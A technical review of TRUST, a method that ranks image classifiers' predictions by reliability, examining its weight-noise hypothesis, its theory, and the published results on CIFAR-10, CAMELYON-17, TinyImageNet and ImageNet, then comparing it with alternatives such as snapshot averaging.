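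It's less clear that the theorem applies to trained features. The smallest cosine belongs to the two points farthest apart, but separation between clusters depends on the closest points. By symmetry, the largest cosine in the example is about +0.29. Trained features are also far from random. In a standard ResNet-50, which Harikumar and Rana use for one dataset, the last features can't be negative, so no two images can have a negative cosine. The neural collapse experiments are better evidence than this theorem for separate clusters.

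Even if the clusters exist, the distance to them may add little to the maximum softmax probability. Shin and Kim measured how far an image's features were from those of either its predicted class or the whole training set. Used alone, the distance to the predicted class gave a failure AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than the distance to the whole set, but this advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with the maximum softmax probability. They concluded that the softmax score already contains most of the information about how the classes are separated. If this also holds for TRUST, its angle would largely repeat the one-pass baseline.

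### The algorithm

TRUST estimates the mode for each test image without searching the training data:

1. Run the image $x$ through the network and fix the predicted class $\hat{y}$.
2. Start with no change to the image ($\Delta = 0$) and adjust $\Delta$ to minimise

$$-\ln p_{\hat{y}}(x+\Delta;\,T) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$$

3. Stop when this loss no longer falls. Harikumar and Rana use $T = 5$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and up to 10,000 steps.
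4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the last layer's features before and after the change:

$$\mathrm{TRUST}(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x+\Delta)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x+\Delta)\rVert}$$

The first term in step 2 is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network assigns $\hat{y}$ a high probability, computed by a softmax with temperature $T$. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. It favours changing only a few pixels and is meant to stop the image from drifting into another cluster.

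TRUST changes only the copy of the image, not the network's weights, and the system still returns the original prediction, so TRUST can't affect accuracy. *TULiP* (2025) instead makes small changes to the weights at test time to get several predictions for the same image. An unrelated method, also called *TRUST* (Dastani, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), adapts a model to shifted data. The Trust Score of Jiang and colleagues, covered in a later section, is a third method.

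Harikumar and Rana call their score a cosine distance, but it is a similarity, so higher values mean more trust. The features of a typical dog photograph should need to turn only slightly, giving a score close to 1. A cat misclassified as a dog may lie at the edge of the "dog" region, in which case its features have to turn further and its score is lower. But the features of the harmless mole beside a ruler may already resemble those of a typical malignant mole. TRUST would then rank this error among the most trusted predictions, as dropout does.

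### The penalty and the temperature

Harikumar and Rana recommend a high penalty weight but use 0.001 in their experiments. Whether this is high depends on how strongly the pixels affect the loss. The effect is easiest to see in a toy classifier with two classes, whose features are simply its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its margin is $v_1x_1 + v_2x_2$, with positive weights. Under an L1 penalty, the cheapest way to raise the margin is to change only the input with the larger weight, $v_{\max}$. The optimisation stops when

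$$\frac{v_{\max}}{T}\,(1-p_T) = \lambda$$

where $p_T$ is the probability of the predicted class at temperature $T$. If $v_{\max}$ is 1, then at their settings $p_T$ is 0.995 and the margin is about 26.5. Every image with a smaller margin ends up at 26.5. Images that start above it don't move at all, so they tie with a score of 1.

A high penalty weight can destroy the ranking. At 0.1, no image in this classifier would move, so all of them would tie. When Harikumar and Rana tried values up to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the most trusted images dropped only modestly, so pixels probably influence their network much more than the inputs influence this one.

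They also give a questionable reason for the temperature. They say that raising it amplifies the difference between the predictions for the original and altered images, but a higher temperature flattens the softmax. For the earlier logits of 3, 1 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 5 lowers the top probability from 0.84 to 0.45.

A better reason is that a high temperature keeps the optimisation going for confident predictions. With a margin of 10, raising the margin by one unit lowers the loss by only about 0.00003 at $T=1$, too little to offset the penalty. At $T=5$, it lowers the loss by about 0.022. In the toy classifier, every image with a margin above 6.9 would tie for first place at $T=1$, compared with only those above 26.5 at $T=5$.

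### The mode comes from the same noisy weights

Noise in the network's weights can still affect the TRUST score, although Harikumar and Rana say that measuring the angle directly bypasses it. The noisy network chooses the predicted class, computes both sets of features and determines how the image changes at every step.

In the toy classifier, this can make TRUST more sensitive to noise than the margin is. Suppose the noise-free weights are 1 and 0.95, and noise raises the second to 1.05.

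| Image | Inputs | Margin without noise | TRUST without noise | Margin with noise | TRUST with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 4) | 9.8 | 0.92 | 10.2 | 0.77 |
| Q | (3, 5) | 7.75 | 0.69 | 8.25 | 0.92 |
| R | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.04 |

The noise hardly affects the margins, and their order stays P, Q, R. However, the noise reverses the order by TRUST, from R, P, Q to Q, P, R. The optimisation changes the first input when there is no noise, because that input has the larger weight. The noise makes it change the second input instead, which turns the features in a different direction.

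R also shows a problem that doesn't depend on noise. Its softmax probability is only 0.73, but without noise it gets the highest possible TRUST score because its features point in the right direction and the cosine ignores their length.

This example is deliberately extreme. In a real image network, the pixels affect the features through many layers, so a small change in the weights might not redirect the whole optimisation. The example shows only that the method does not guarantee robustness to weight noise.

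More computation doesn't solve this problem either. Harikumar and Rana expect a longer optimisation to locate the mode more precisely, but the search still uses the noisy network, so the best altered image it finds may differ from the one that noise-free weights would give. In their CIFAR-10 test, accuracy on the 80% most trusted images was 98.01% after 10 steps and 98.09% after 100. Ten steps had already produced almost the same ranking as 100.

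The altered image also may not lie near any training cluster. The loss favours high confidence and small pixel changes, but it doesn't use any training images. A network can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, so high confidence alone doesn't show that the optimisation has reached a mode. A simple check would be to measure whether the altered images' features are closer than the originals' to those of real training images. Harikumar and Rana don't report this.

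### The bound on sorting errors

Harikumar and Rana's main theoretical argument compares noise in an angle with noise in an ordinary score. Let $\omega$ be the angle between an image's features and its mode. If noise changes the angle by a small amount $\delta$, the cosine becomes

$$\cos(\omega+\delta) \approx \cos\omega - \delta\sin\omega$$

If the noise in the angle has standard deviation $\sigma_\omega$, the noise in the cosine has standard deviation $\sigma_\omega\sin\omega$, which is smaller unless the angle is 90°. The TRUST paper concludes that ranking by the cosine causes no more sorting errors than ranking by a score whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma_\omega$.

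The comparison assumes that the two kinds of noise have the same numerical size, although one is an angle in radians and the other might be a probability or an entropy. There is no stated reason why the same weight noise would produce equal numbers on such different scales.

Taking the cosine also shrinks the differences between images by the same factor as the noise. Suppose two images have angles of 10° and 12°, with independent noise of 2° in each. Ranked by angle, they swap places 24% of the time. Their cosines differ by only 0.0067, but the noise in each cosine is also about 0.0067, so the chance of a swap is still 24%. The cosine always falls as the angle grows, so ranking by cosine gives the same order as ranking by angle, just as the increasing functions used for calibration preserve order. The comparison in the theorem is with noise of 0.035 (2° in radians) added directly to the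 cosines. That would swap the images 45% of the time, but no actual confidence score has been shown to behave this way.

Harikumar and Rana add that for an angle of 5°, an ordinary score would match TRUST only if it had about a hundredth of the noise. That is roughly the ratio of the variances, $\sin^2 5°$ or about 1/130, but the ratio of the standard deviations is only about 1/11. Even that advantage assumes equal noise on both scales.

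### What the method may still get right

The case for TRUST doesn't have to depend on this theorem. Its score compares two sets of features from the same network, so some of the weight noise may affect both in the same way and cancel out. For example, noise that made both feature vectors 10% longer would not change the cosine between them, whereas longer features make softmax probabilities more extreme. The noise could still affect where the optimisation stops, so the cancellation would be only partial.

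The angle can also contain information that the softmax score lacks. In the toy classifier without noise, inputs of (9.8, 0) and (6, 4) have the same margin and therefore the same softmax probability. Their TRUST scores are 1.00 and 0.92, because the second input's features have to turn further. If predictions with less typical features are wrong more often, TRUST will rank predictions better than the softmax score does. Optimising at a high temperature can also separate images whose softmax probabilities have all rounded to 1.

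The most defensible version of the hypothesis is therefore that weight noise is one of several causes of poor rankings and that, in real networks, it disturbs the angle less than it disturbs softmax or dropout scores, relative to how much each varies between images. This is plausible but has to be measured.

### How to test the hypothesis

Harikumar and Rana don't measure or vary the noise in the weights, so even if TRUST ranks predictions well, their results can't show that reduced noise is the reason. No independent test of the hypothesis seems to have been published. Researchers could test it directly by adding a known amount of noise to a trained network's weights and tracking how each score's ranking changes.

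Researchers who work on analog computer chips already do much of this. Such chips store weights as electrical properties of physical devices, which are never exactly right. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) models these errors as Gaussian noise. As part of preparing a network for such a chip, its authors added the noise to the trained weights, ran the training images through and recorded the accuracy. A test of TRUST would also need to record the ranking:

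1. Add Gaussian noise to the weights at several levels, from zero up to the point where many predicted classes change. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) mentions two ways to set its size, either relative to the largest weight or in proportion to each weight. The test should try both.
2. Make about 20 noisy copies of the network at each level, and use each copy for the whole test set. Drawing new noise for every image would wrongly make the noise independent between images.
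3. Rank the test images on each copy by maximum softmax probability, predictive entropy from dropout and TRUST. All three should rank the same predictions, so the comparison should use only images whose predicted class stays the same, and report how many it leaves out.
4. Plot AURC and AUGRC against the noise level for each score.

If the hypothesis is right, the softmax and dropout rankings should get worse while nearly all the predicted classes stay the same, and the TRUST ranking should get worse more slowly. If the softmax ranking hardly changes until many predicted classes change, weight noise is probably not a major cause of its errors. If all three rankings get worse at the same rate, weight noise matters but TRUST doesn't correct for it.

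Two experiments could show where noise enters the TRUST score. In the first, researchers would add noise only to the last layer. The original image's features would stay the same, so any change in its score must come from the search for the altered image. In the second, they would find the altered image with the original network and calculate the cosine with a noisy copy of that network, which would isolate the effect of noise on the features.

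Adding noise to the weights shows how sensitive a ranking is, but not how much noise the trained network already had. Researchers could instead try to reduce the noise, for example by averaging the weights from several late stages of training. If the softmax ranking then improved while the predicted classes stayed the same, the hypothesis would have much stronger support.

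## What the TRUST experiments show

On CIFAR-10, TRUST ranked one network's predictions better than that network's own confidence did. Harikumar and Rana's other results are harder to interpret because they mostly compare TRUST with different networks, and never with the maximum softmax probability of a network trained in the ordinary way.

### The four datasets

Harikumar and Rana used a separate network for each dataset:

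- **CIFAR-10:** the classifier was a PreactResNet18, a convolutional network.
- **CAMELYON-17:** another PreactResNet18 labeled patches of lymph node tissue as malignant or benign. It trained on 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the 85,054 test patches came from a different hospital.
- **TinyImageNet:** a ResNet50 classified photographs from 200 classes, but the results cover only classes with an accuracy of at least 60%.
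- **ImageNet:** a pretrained vision transformer classified photographs from 100 classes, drawn at random from those with an accuracy of 80 to 90%.

The last two results cover only classes selected by accuracy, so they don't describe the full datasets. The ResNet50 classified 65.19% of all TinyImageNet images correctly, but 76.29% of those in the selected classes.

The dropout baseline in the TRUST experiments added dropout to the convolutional networks, at a rate of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for CAMELYON-17 and TinyImageNet. It averaged the predictions of 50 forward passes and ranked the images by entropy.

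The percentage columns in the table give the accuracy on all predictions, on the most trusted 80%, and so on down to the most trusted 20%. "TRUST" alone means TRUST applied to a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

| Dataset | Method | AURC | AUSE | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 0.024 | 0.019 | 89.0 | 97.88 | 97.95 | 98.08 | 98.15 |
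| | Density-aware | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 86.61 | 96.64 | 99.33 | 99.83 | 99.95 |
| | ViM | 0.076 | 0.073 | 92.06 | 92.25 | 92.38 | 92.40 | 92.65 |
| | SIRC with feature size (two versions) | 0.083 | 0.079 | 92.06 | 92.15 | 92.47 | 92.30 | 91.30 |
| | SIRC with residual (two versions) | 0.076 | 0.073 | 92.06 | 92.25 / 92.27 | 92.38 / 92.26 | 92.40 | 92.65 |
| | LogitNorm | 0.009 | 0.007 | 94.36 | 98.53 | 99.38 | 99.75 | 99.95 |
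| | LogitNorm with TRUST | 0.006 | 0.005 | 94.36 | 99.21 | 99.82 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| | TRUST | 0.011 | 0.007 | 92.06 | 98.19 | 99.65 | 99.98 | 100.0 |
| CAMELYON-17 | Dropout | 0.14 | 0.164 | 85.24 | 87.77 | 85.61 | 81.93 | 87.03 |
| | TRUST | 0.10 | 0.089 | 83.52 | 85.86 | 88.25 | 90.41 | 93.46 |
| TinyImageNet | Dropout | 0.09 | 0.040 | 81.71 | 94.29 | 94.29 | 92.88 | 88.57 |
| | TRUST | 0.07 | 0.037 | 76.29 | 85.36 | 93.33 | 97.14 | 100.0 |
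| ImageNet | TRUST | 0.11 | 0.096 | 85.62 | 86.52 | 87.17 | 88.75 | 92.20 |

### LogitNorm with and without TRUST

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced LogitNorm, a training loss that divides an image's logits by the length of the logit vector, so the network can't lower its loss just by making the logits larger. It was designed to help a network recognise images from outside its training classes. Networks trained with it still usually use the maximum softmax probability as their confidence score.

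The two LogitNorm rows are the cleanest comparison in the table because they rank the same predictions from the same network. About 564 of the 10,000 predictions are wrong. Based on the published percentages, the 8,000 most trusted include about 118 errors without TRUST and 63 with it. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain this difference of 55, which would be about four standard errors even if the two groups of errors had no images in common.

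However, LogitNorm's ranking may be easy to beat. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared LogitNorm with ordinary training on three CIFAR-10 networks. AURC was higher with LogitNorm on all three, which means a worse ranking. It rose from 0.0095 to 0.0126, from 0.0048 to 0.0058 and from 0.0057 to 0.0109. TRUST may therefore have recovered information that LogitNorm's softmax score had lost, in which case the gain on an ordinary network could be smaller.

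### TRUST against dropout

TRUST had a lower AURC than dropout on all three datasets where Harikumar and Rana tested both. But the dropout networks are different classifiers with different accuracies, so the AURC comparison reflects accuracy as well as ranking.

On CIFAR-10, the dropout network had an error rate of 11.0%, compared with 7.9% for the network used with TRUST. Its AURC was also higher, at 0.024 compared with 0.011. If AURC fell in proportion to the error rate, lowering the dropout network's error rate to 7.9% would reduce its AURC to about 0.017, closing roughly half of the gap. The rest of the gap is probably because TRUST ranked the predictions better.

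On TinyImageNet, the TRUST network was more accurate on the accepted images at 20% and 40% coverage, while the dropout network was more accurate at 60%, 80% and 100%. At 80%, the dropout network classified 94.29% of the accepted images correctly, compared with 85.36% for the TRUST network. A user who wants to automate most cases would prefer the dropout network.

Dropout would probably have the better AUGRC here as well. Joining the five published points with straight lines gives an AUGRC of about 0.045 for dropout and 0.057 for TRUST. TRUST has the lower AURC because fewer of its most trusted images are misclassified, and AURC gives the most weight to errors among those images.

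The TinyImageNet test set also seems very small. Nine of its ten accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correctly classified images if the set had 350 images. At that size, TRUST would have made no errors among its 70 most trusted images, compared with eight for dropout.

On CAMELYON-17, TRUST was ahead up to 60% coverage and dropout was ahead from 80%. The dropout ranking was hardly better than a random order, whose AURC would be about 0.148. The test is less informative than its size suggests, because the 85,054 patches come from only ten slides and one unusual slide could produce many related errors.

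Harikumar and Rana say that accuracy rises steadily as coverage falls with TRUST, but not with dropout, ViM or SIRC. Their claim about dropout holds on CAMELYON-17 and TinyImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises at every published step with both dropout and ViM, although finer steps might show a dip. ViM's rise, from 92.06% to 92.65%, is too small to be useful, so a steady rise alone is weak evidence of a good ranking.

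### Checking AUSE against AURC

With 0/1 error and no rescaling, AUSE should equal AURC minus the oracle's AURC, which depends only on the error rate. The expected values below apply that formula to the published accuracies and AURC values, and are not Harikumar and Rana's own figures. The last column gives normalised AURC, where the oracle scores 0 and a random order scores 1.

| Dataset and method | Oracle AURC | Expected AUSE | Published AUSE | Normalised AURC |
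|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, density-aware | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, ViM and SIRC with residual | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, SIRC with feature size | 0.003 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, LogitNorm with TRUST | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, TRUST | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
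| CAMELYON-17, dropout | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.164 | 0.94 |
| CAMELYON-17, TRUST | 0.014 | 0.09 | 0.089 | 0.57 |
| TinyImageNet, dropout | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0.040 | 0.44 |
| TinyImageNet, TRUST | 0.031 | 0.04 | 0.037 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, TRUST | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.75 |

Every row agrees within rounding except the three dropout rows. The CIFAR-10 row is just outside rounding error, but the CAMELYON-17 and TinyImageNet rows are far off. On CAMELYON-17, the published AUSE is larger than the AURC, which is impossible under the basic definitions. Joining the published accuracies with straight lines gives an AURC of about 0.14 for CAMELYON-17 and 0.09 for TinyImageNet, so the published AURC values fit the accuracies and the AUSE values are the inconsistent ones.

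A different definition of AUSE might explain this. *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020) and *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures* use the Brier score as the error for classification, which could raise or lower AUSE. But the other rows match AUSE computed with 0/1 error, so Harikumar and Rana would have had to use the Brier score for dropout alone. Dividing by the initial error, as in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, doesn't fit, because it would give about 0.87 for CAMELYON-17 and 0.39 for TinyImageNet.

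Ties could also explain all three rows. Harikumar and Rana don't say whether they averaged the probabilities from the 50 passes or only the predicted classes. If they averaged the predicted classes, every image on which all 50 passes agreed would have an entropy of exactly zero. A large share of the images would then tie for first place, and AURC and AUSE could disagree in either direction if the two calculations ordered the tied images differently.

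The CIFAR-10 errors fit this explanation. The published accuracies imply about 37, 40, 46, 47 and 930 errors in the five fifths of the dropout ranking, from most to least trusted. The first four counts differ by no more than chance would produce if the score had not ordered those 8,000 images at all. Ties could also explain the 23% error rate in the second fifth on CAMELYON-17, if the software left tied patches in file order and patches from the same slide were stored together.

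The individual scores would confirm or refute this conjecture. If it is right, the experiments compared TRUST with a coarse form of dropout, and ranking by the averaged probabilities might have done better.

### The density-aware, ViM and SIRC baselines

The density-aware method, which trains its own network to estimate uncertainty, has a much worse AURC than TRUST (0.0196 compared with 0.011) but a slightly better normalised AURC (0.08 compared with 0.10). It therefore ranks its predictions at least as well as TRUST by this measure, and its worse AURC comes from its higher error rate (13.4% compared with 7.9%).

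The ViM and SIRC rankings look random. Ordering these predictions randomly gives an average AURC of 0.079, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. The published values of 0.076 and 0.083 are both within two standard deviations of that average, so the two SIRC rows at 0.083 aren't evidence that the order is reversed.

A random order is surprising because SIRC is built on a softmax score. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed it to reject unfamiliar images while keeping the softmax ranking of familiar ones. With the maximum softmax probability $p_{\max}$ as the first score, it is

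$$\kappa(x) = -\big(1-p_{\max}(x)\big)\left(1+e^{-b\,(S(x)-a)}\right)$$

The second score, $S$, is either the summed size of the features or the negative of the residual, the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average of $S$ and $b$ to one over the standard deviation. The second factor is then only about 1.05 for a typical familiar image, so the softmax part mostly determines the order.

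The tests used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Used alone, maximum softmax probability had a failure AUROC of 90.4%, compared with 48.1% for feature size and 47.6% for the residual. SIRC was usually less than 0.2 points below the softmax score it uses. ViM, which adds the residual to a score computed from the logits, reached 80.6%.

In the CIFAR-10 results, SIRC's second score seems to have determined the order. The two SIRC versions that use feature size have identical results, although one starts from maximum softmax probability and the other from entropy. The versions that use the residual have nearly identical results to each other and to ViM.

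This could happen if $a$ and $b$ didn't suit the features of the CIFAR-10 network. In single precision, nonzero values of $1-p_{\max}$ vary by a factor of less than a hundred million. If the exponent varied by 100 between images, the second factor would vary more than $10^{43}$-fold and outweigh the softmax part. Harikumar and Rana don't state their values of $a$ and $b$, so these rows are weak evidence of how SIRC performs when tuned as intended.

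### The missing softmax baseline

The most important missing comparison is with the maximum softmax probability of the cross-entropy network, because it would rank the same predictions that TRUST ranks. Harikumar and Rana could have computed it with almost no extra computation, since every TRUST calculation starts with the network's ordinary output.

Results from other networks suggest that this baseline would be competitive. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) includes two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks ranked by softmax confidence:

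| CIFAR-10 network and score | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, softmax | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | 0.13 |
| Wide residual network, softmax | 0.0049 | 0.0039 | 0.09 |
| PreactResNet18, TRUST | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.10 |

The normalised values come from the published AURC and excess AURC. TRUST falls between the two softmax rankings, so it ranks predictions no better than some networks do with one pass. The networks differ, however, so this doesn't show that TRUST adds nothing.

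Softmax confidence has also been hard to beat in broader tests. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that none of the prevalent methods outperformed it across a range of realistic causes of failure. The paper recommends computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or scaling the logits first, so that rounding doesn't make the baseline look worse than it is. Shin and Kim tested a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and found that maximum softmax probability had an average excess AURC of 0.110, the lowest of the five scores that use only the logits.

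The ImageNet result has no baseline. A random order would have an AURC of about 0.144, so TRUST's 0.11 removes only about a quarter of the avoidable area. Predictions on the chosen classes may be hard for any score to rank, or the method may work less well on a vision transformer. A softmax baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

The table also has no repeated training runs. The 0.0099 for the ResNet110 above has a spread of ±0.0013 between runs, and the wide residual network has a spread of ±0.0003. LogitNorm with TRUST improves on plain LogitNorm by 0.003 in AURC, measured on one network. Retraining that network several times would show whether the gain is typical.

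### Cost and the number of steps

Harikumar and Rana say that TRUST can take several seconds per image on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, and is unsuitable for real-time use. At three seconds per image, processing the CIFAR-10 test set would take more than eight hours, and the CAMELYON-17 test set about three days. A radiology department might still accept a few seconds' delay for a difficult scan.

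Most of that time seems unnecessary on CIFAR-10, where 10 optimisation steps ranked the images almost as well as 100. Based on the published accuracies, even the full 10,000 steps reduced the errors among the 8,000 most trusted images only from about 159 to 145. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as a forward one. Ten steps are therefore roughly equivalent to 30 forward passes, fewer than the 50 in the dropout baseline. Harikumar and Rana don't report a similar test on the other datasets, where larger images might need more steps.

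The TRUST paper also suggests setting a separate threshold for each class, because cats, dogs and birds are harder to classify than other CIFAR-10 classes. It estimates that this would cover about 52% of the test images at nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 30% for a single threshold. But after 100 steps, predictions for the most trusted half of all images were already 99.84% correct, with eight errors in 5,000 images. The benefit of separate thresholds therefore depends on whether that error rate is acceptable.

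### Altered images and smaller networks

Harikumar and Rana added noise and blur to the CIFAR-10 test images and changed their brightness. Accuracy still rose as coverage fell. For each altered set, they measured how far the distribution of TRUST scores had shifted from that of the training images. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this shift grew. Measuring the shift could help a hospital notice that a classifier has become less reliable before anyone labels the new images, but Harikumar and Rana didn't test whether softmax confidence could be used the same way.

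The evidence on recognising unfamiliar images is less complete. Harikumar and Rana show that TRUST scores are distributed differently for photographs of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, but they don't report how often the score separates the two. Wei and colleagues report this for LogitNorm, which cut the share of house numbers accepted from 50% with ordinary training to 8% when the threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

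Harikumar and Rana report that TRUST works less well on smaller networks. The two smallest networks they tested have six and eight layers and reach 74% and 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the weaker results could come from either their size or their lower accuracy.

TRUST ranked the test images in a similar order for the two most accurate CIFAR-10 networks, PreactResNet18 and VGG11. The rankings should agree less if independent noise in each network's weights strongly disturbs the TRUST score, so their similarity is weak evidence that the score resists noise. But Harikumar and Rana don't report how well the two networks' rankings agree under softmax confidence, so the result can't show that TRUST resists noise better than softmax confidence does.

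## Other ways to repair the ranking of a trained classifier

TRUST re-ranks a classifier's predictions by reliability without changing the predictions themselves. Several methods with the same aim need less computation. Some combine the network with earlier versions of itself, some compute confidence from the logits with a different formula, and others compare an image's features with those of training images.

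### How much a better score can gain

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap at coverage $c$ as the hindsight oracle's accuracy on the predictions it accepts minus the real system's accuracy on the predictions it accepts. The average gap over all coverages equals excess AURC.

For a fixed classifier, the gap has two parts. Let $\bar{e}_c$ be the average error probability $e(x)$ among the accepted predictions, $\bar{e}^{\,*}_c$ the same average under the ideal order, and $a^*_c$ the oracle's accuracy. Then

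$$\Delta(c) = \big(a^*_c - (1-\bar{e}^{\,*}_c)\big) + \big(\bar{e}_c - \bar{e}^{\,*}_c\big)$$

The second part is the ranking error, which limits how much a new score can improve the result. Suppose that at 50% coverage, accuracy on the accepted predictions is 100% with the oracle, 97% with the ideal order and 94% with the current score. A better score could then add at most three points. Gaining the other three would require a better classifier or more informative inputs.

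Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap further into five sources: ambiguous labels, a model too weak to find the best prediction, ranking error, chance in a finite test set, and practical problems such as poor optimisation or a shift in the data. The list is a useful guide to what might be wrong, but the bound they derive from it can fail as printed. Suppose all inputs look alike, 10% of them belong to class 1, and the classifier always predicts class 1. At 10% coverage, the oracle is always right and the classifier is right 10% of the time, so the gap is 0.9, but their terms for ambiguity, model weakness and ranking add up to 0.1.

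The mistake is in the term for model weakness, which compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the label is class 1. In this example those are the same number. Comparing the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the best possible prediction is right instead gives 0.8, which restores the bound.

They also suggest testing for remaining ranking error by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If the second model can't beat the classifier's own confidence at this, a new score probably won't improve the ranking much.

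### Earlier snapshots of the network

Geifman and colleagues found that the ranking of high-confidence predictions gets worse late in training. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a snapshot of the weights after each one. They measured excess AURC separately for the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence and the 5,000 with the lowest. The ranking of the low-confidence half improved until the end of training, but the ranking of the high-confidence half deteriorated after about epoch 130, and the final network was among the worst at it. They say the same happened on their other datasets, but they published the curves only for CIFAR-100.

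Their explanation is that the network learns easy images early. Later training concentrates on the hard images, whose loss is still large, and disturbs the network's confidence in its predictions for the easy ones.

This finding resembles the weight-noise hypothesis in that late changes to the weights disturb the order of images that the network already classifies correctly, but the timing fits a gradual drift better than random noise. Geifman and colleagues halved the step size every 20 epochs, so each step was about 64 times larger at epoch 130 than at the end. If random noise from the latest steps disturbed the order, the snapshot from epoch 130 should have ranked the easy cases worse than the final network did. The result is also evidence against Harikumar and Rana's suggestion that noise remains because training stops too early, at least for the easy cases.

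Geifman and colleagues developed two methods from this observation. Both keep the final network's predictions, so accuracy can't explain any change in excess AURC. The more elaborate one, pointwise early stopping, chooses a snapshot for each level of confidence:

1. Take a labelled set of images that the network didn't train on, and select the least confident third.
2. Find the snapshot whose scores give these images the lowest excess AURC. Store it with the highest score it gives to any of them.
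3. Remove these images and repeat with the next group until none are left.
4. Test a new image against the stored snapshots in order, starting with the one for the least confident group. The image joins the first group whose stored limit it doesn't exceed, and each later group ranks above all the earlier ones.

In ten random splits of the data, this method lowered the excess AURC of maximum softmax probability by 18% on CIFAR-100, 9% on house numbers, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. With 7,000 labelled images, 250 snapshots and 100 dropout passes per image, applying the search to dropout would take 175 million forward passes, so it was used only with softmax.

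The simpler method, averaged early stopping, needs no labels. It averages the confidence in the final network's predicted class over $k$ snapshots:

$$\kappa_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\kappa\big(x, \hat{y}(x) \mid f^{[i]}\big)$$

Here $f^{[i]}$ is the $i$-th chosen snapshot, and the snapshots are evenly spaced from 40% of the way through training to the end. Images that the network learned early get high confidence from nearly all the snapshots, so their average confidence is higher than that of images it learned late. The table gives excess AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the final network and for the average of 30 snapshots.

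| Dataset | Softmax, final network | Softmax, 30 snapshots | Dropout, final network | Dropout, 30 snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.78 | 4.49 | 5.03 | 4.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.97 | 39.90 | 47.68 | 46.56 |
| House numbers | 4.24 | 3.77 | 4.53 | 3.81 |
| ImageNet | 99.68 | 96.09 | not tested | not tested |

Averaging improved the softmax ranking by 6% and 22% on the two CIFAR datasets, but the dropout ranking by only 1% and 2%. On house numbers, it helped dropout more than softmax. After averaging, softmax ranked predictions better than dropout on all three datasets where both were tested, although dropout had started ahead on CIFAR-100.

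Averaging only 10 snapshots made the dropout ranking worse on both CIFAR datasets and the softmax ranking slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Averaging 30 improved every score tested, including that of a deep ensemble.

The method needs storage for 30 copies of the weights and 30 forward passes per image. With a dropout score that takes 100 passes, it requires 3,000 passes per image. Anyone who has only the final weights must train the model again to use the method.

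Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, develops a related method that measures how unstable a prediction was across the checkpoints saved during training. He says it matches the best existing methods for abstention without the computation a deep ensemble requires. He also reports that it remained effective under differentially private training, which adds noise to protect individual training examples, while many other scores deteriorated. This is encouraging for work on noisy weights, but noise added throughout training may affect a network differently from small errors left in its final weights.

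### Averaging or removing weights

Averaging the weights themselves avoids the extra passes. It replaces $k$ snapshots with a single network:

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w^{(i)}$$

Averaging snapshots of the weights reduces weight noise directly. If each snapshot's weights deviated independently from their noise-free values, averaging 25 snapshots would cut the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth. Snapshots taken close together share most of their deviations, so the real reduction would be smaller.

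Geifman and colleagues distinguish weight averaging from their own method because averaging combines snapshots of a network that has already finished training. Averaging therefore wouldn't restore the better ordering of easy cases from the middle of training. Rabanser and Papernot recommend averaging late checkpoints to reduce optimisation error, but didn't separately measure its effect on the ranking.

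The averaged network can also predict different classes from the original network. To test the ranking alone, researchers would keep the original network's predictions and use the averaged network's probability for each of those predicted classes as the confidence score.

Zhu and colleagues propose using flat minima to improve failure prediction. A minimum is flat if the loss hardly changes when the weights move a little in any direction. A network at a flat minimum should tolerate weight noise better than one at a sharp minimum. But the loss is an average over many images, so it can stay almost constant while the order of individual scores changes. Reaching a flat minimum also takes extra training, so this method can't repair a network whose weights must stay fixed.

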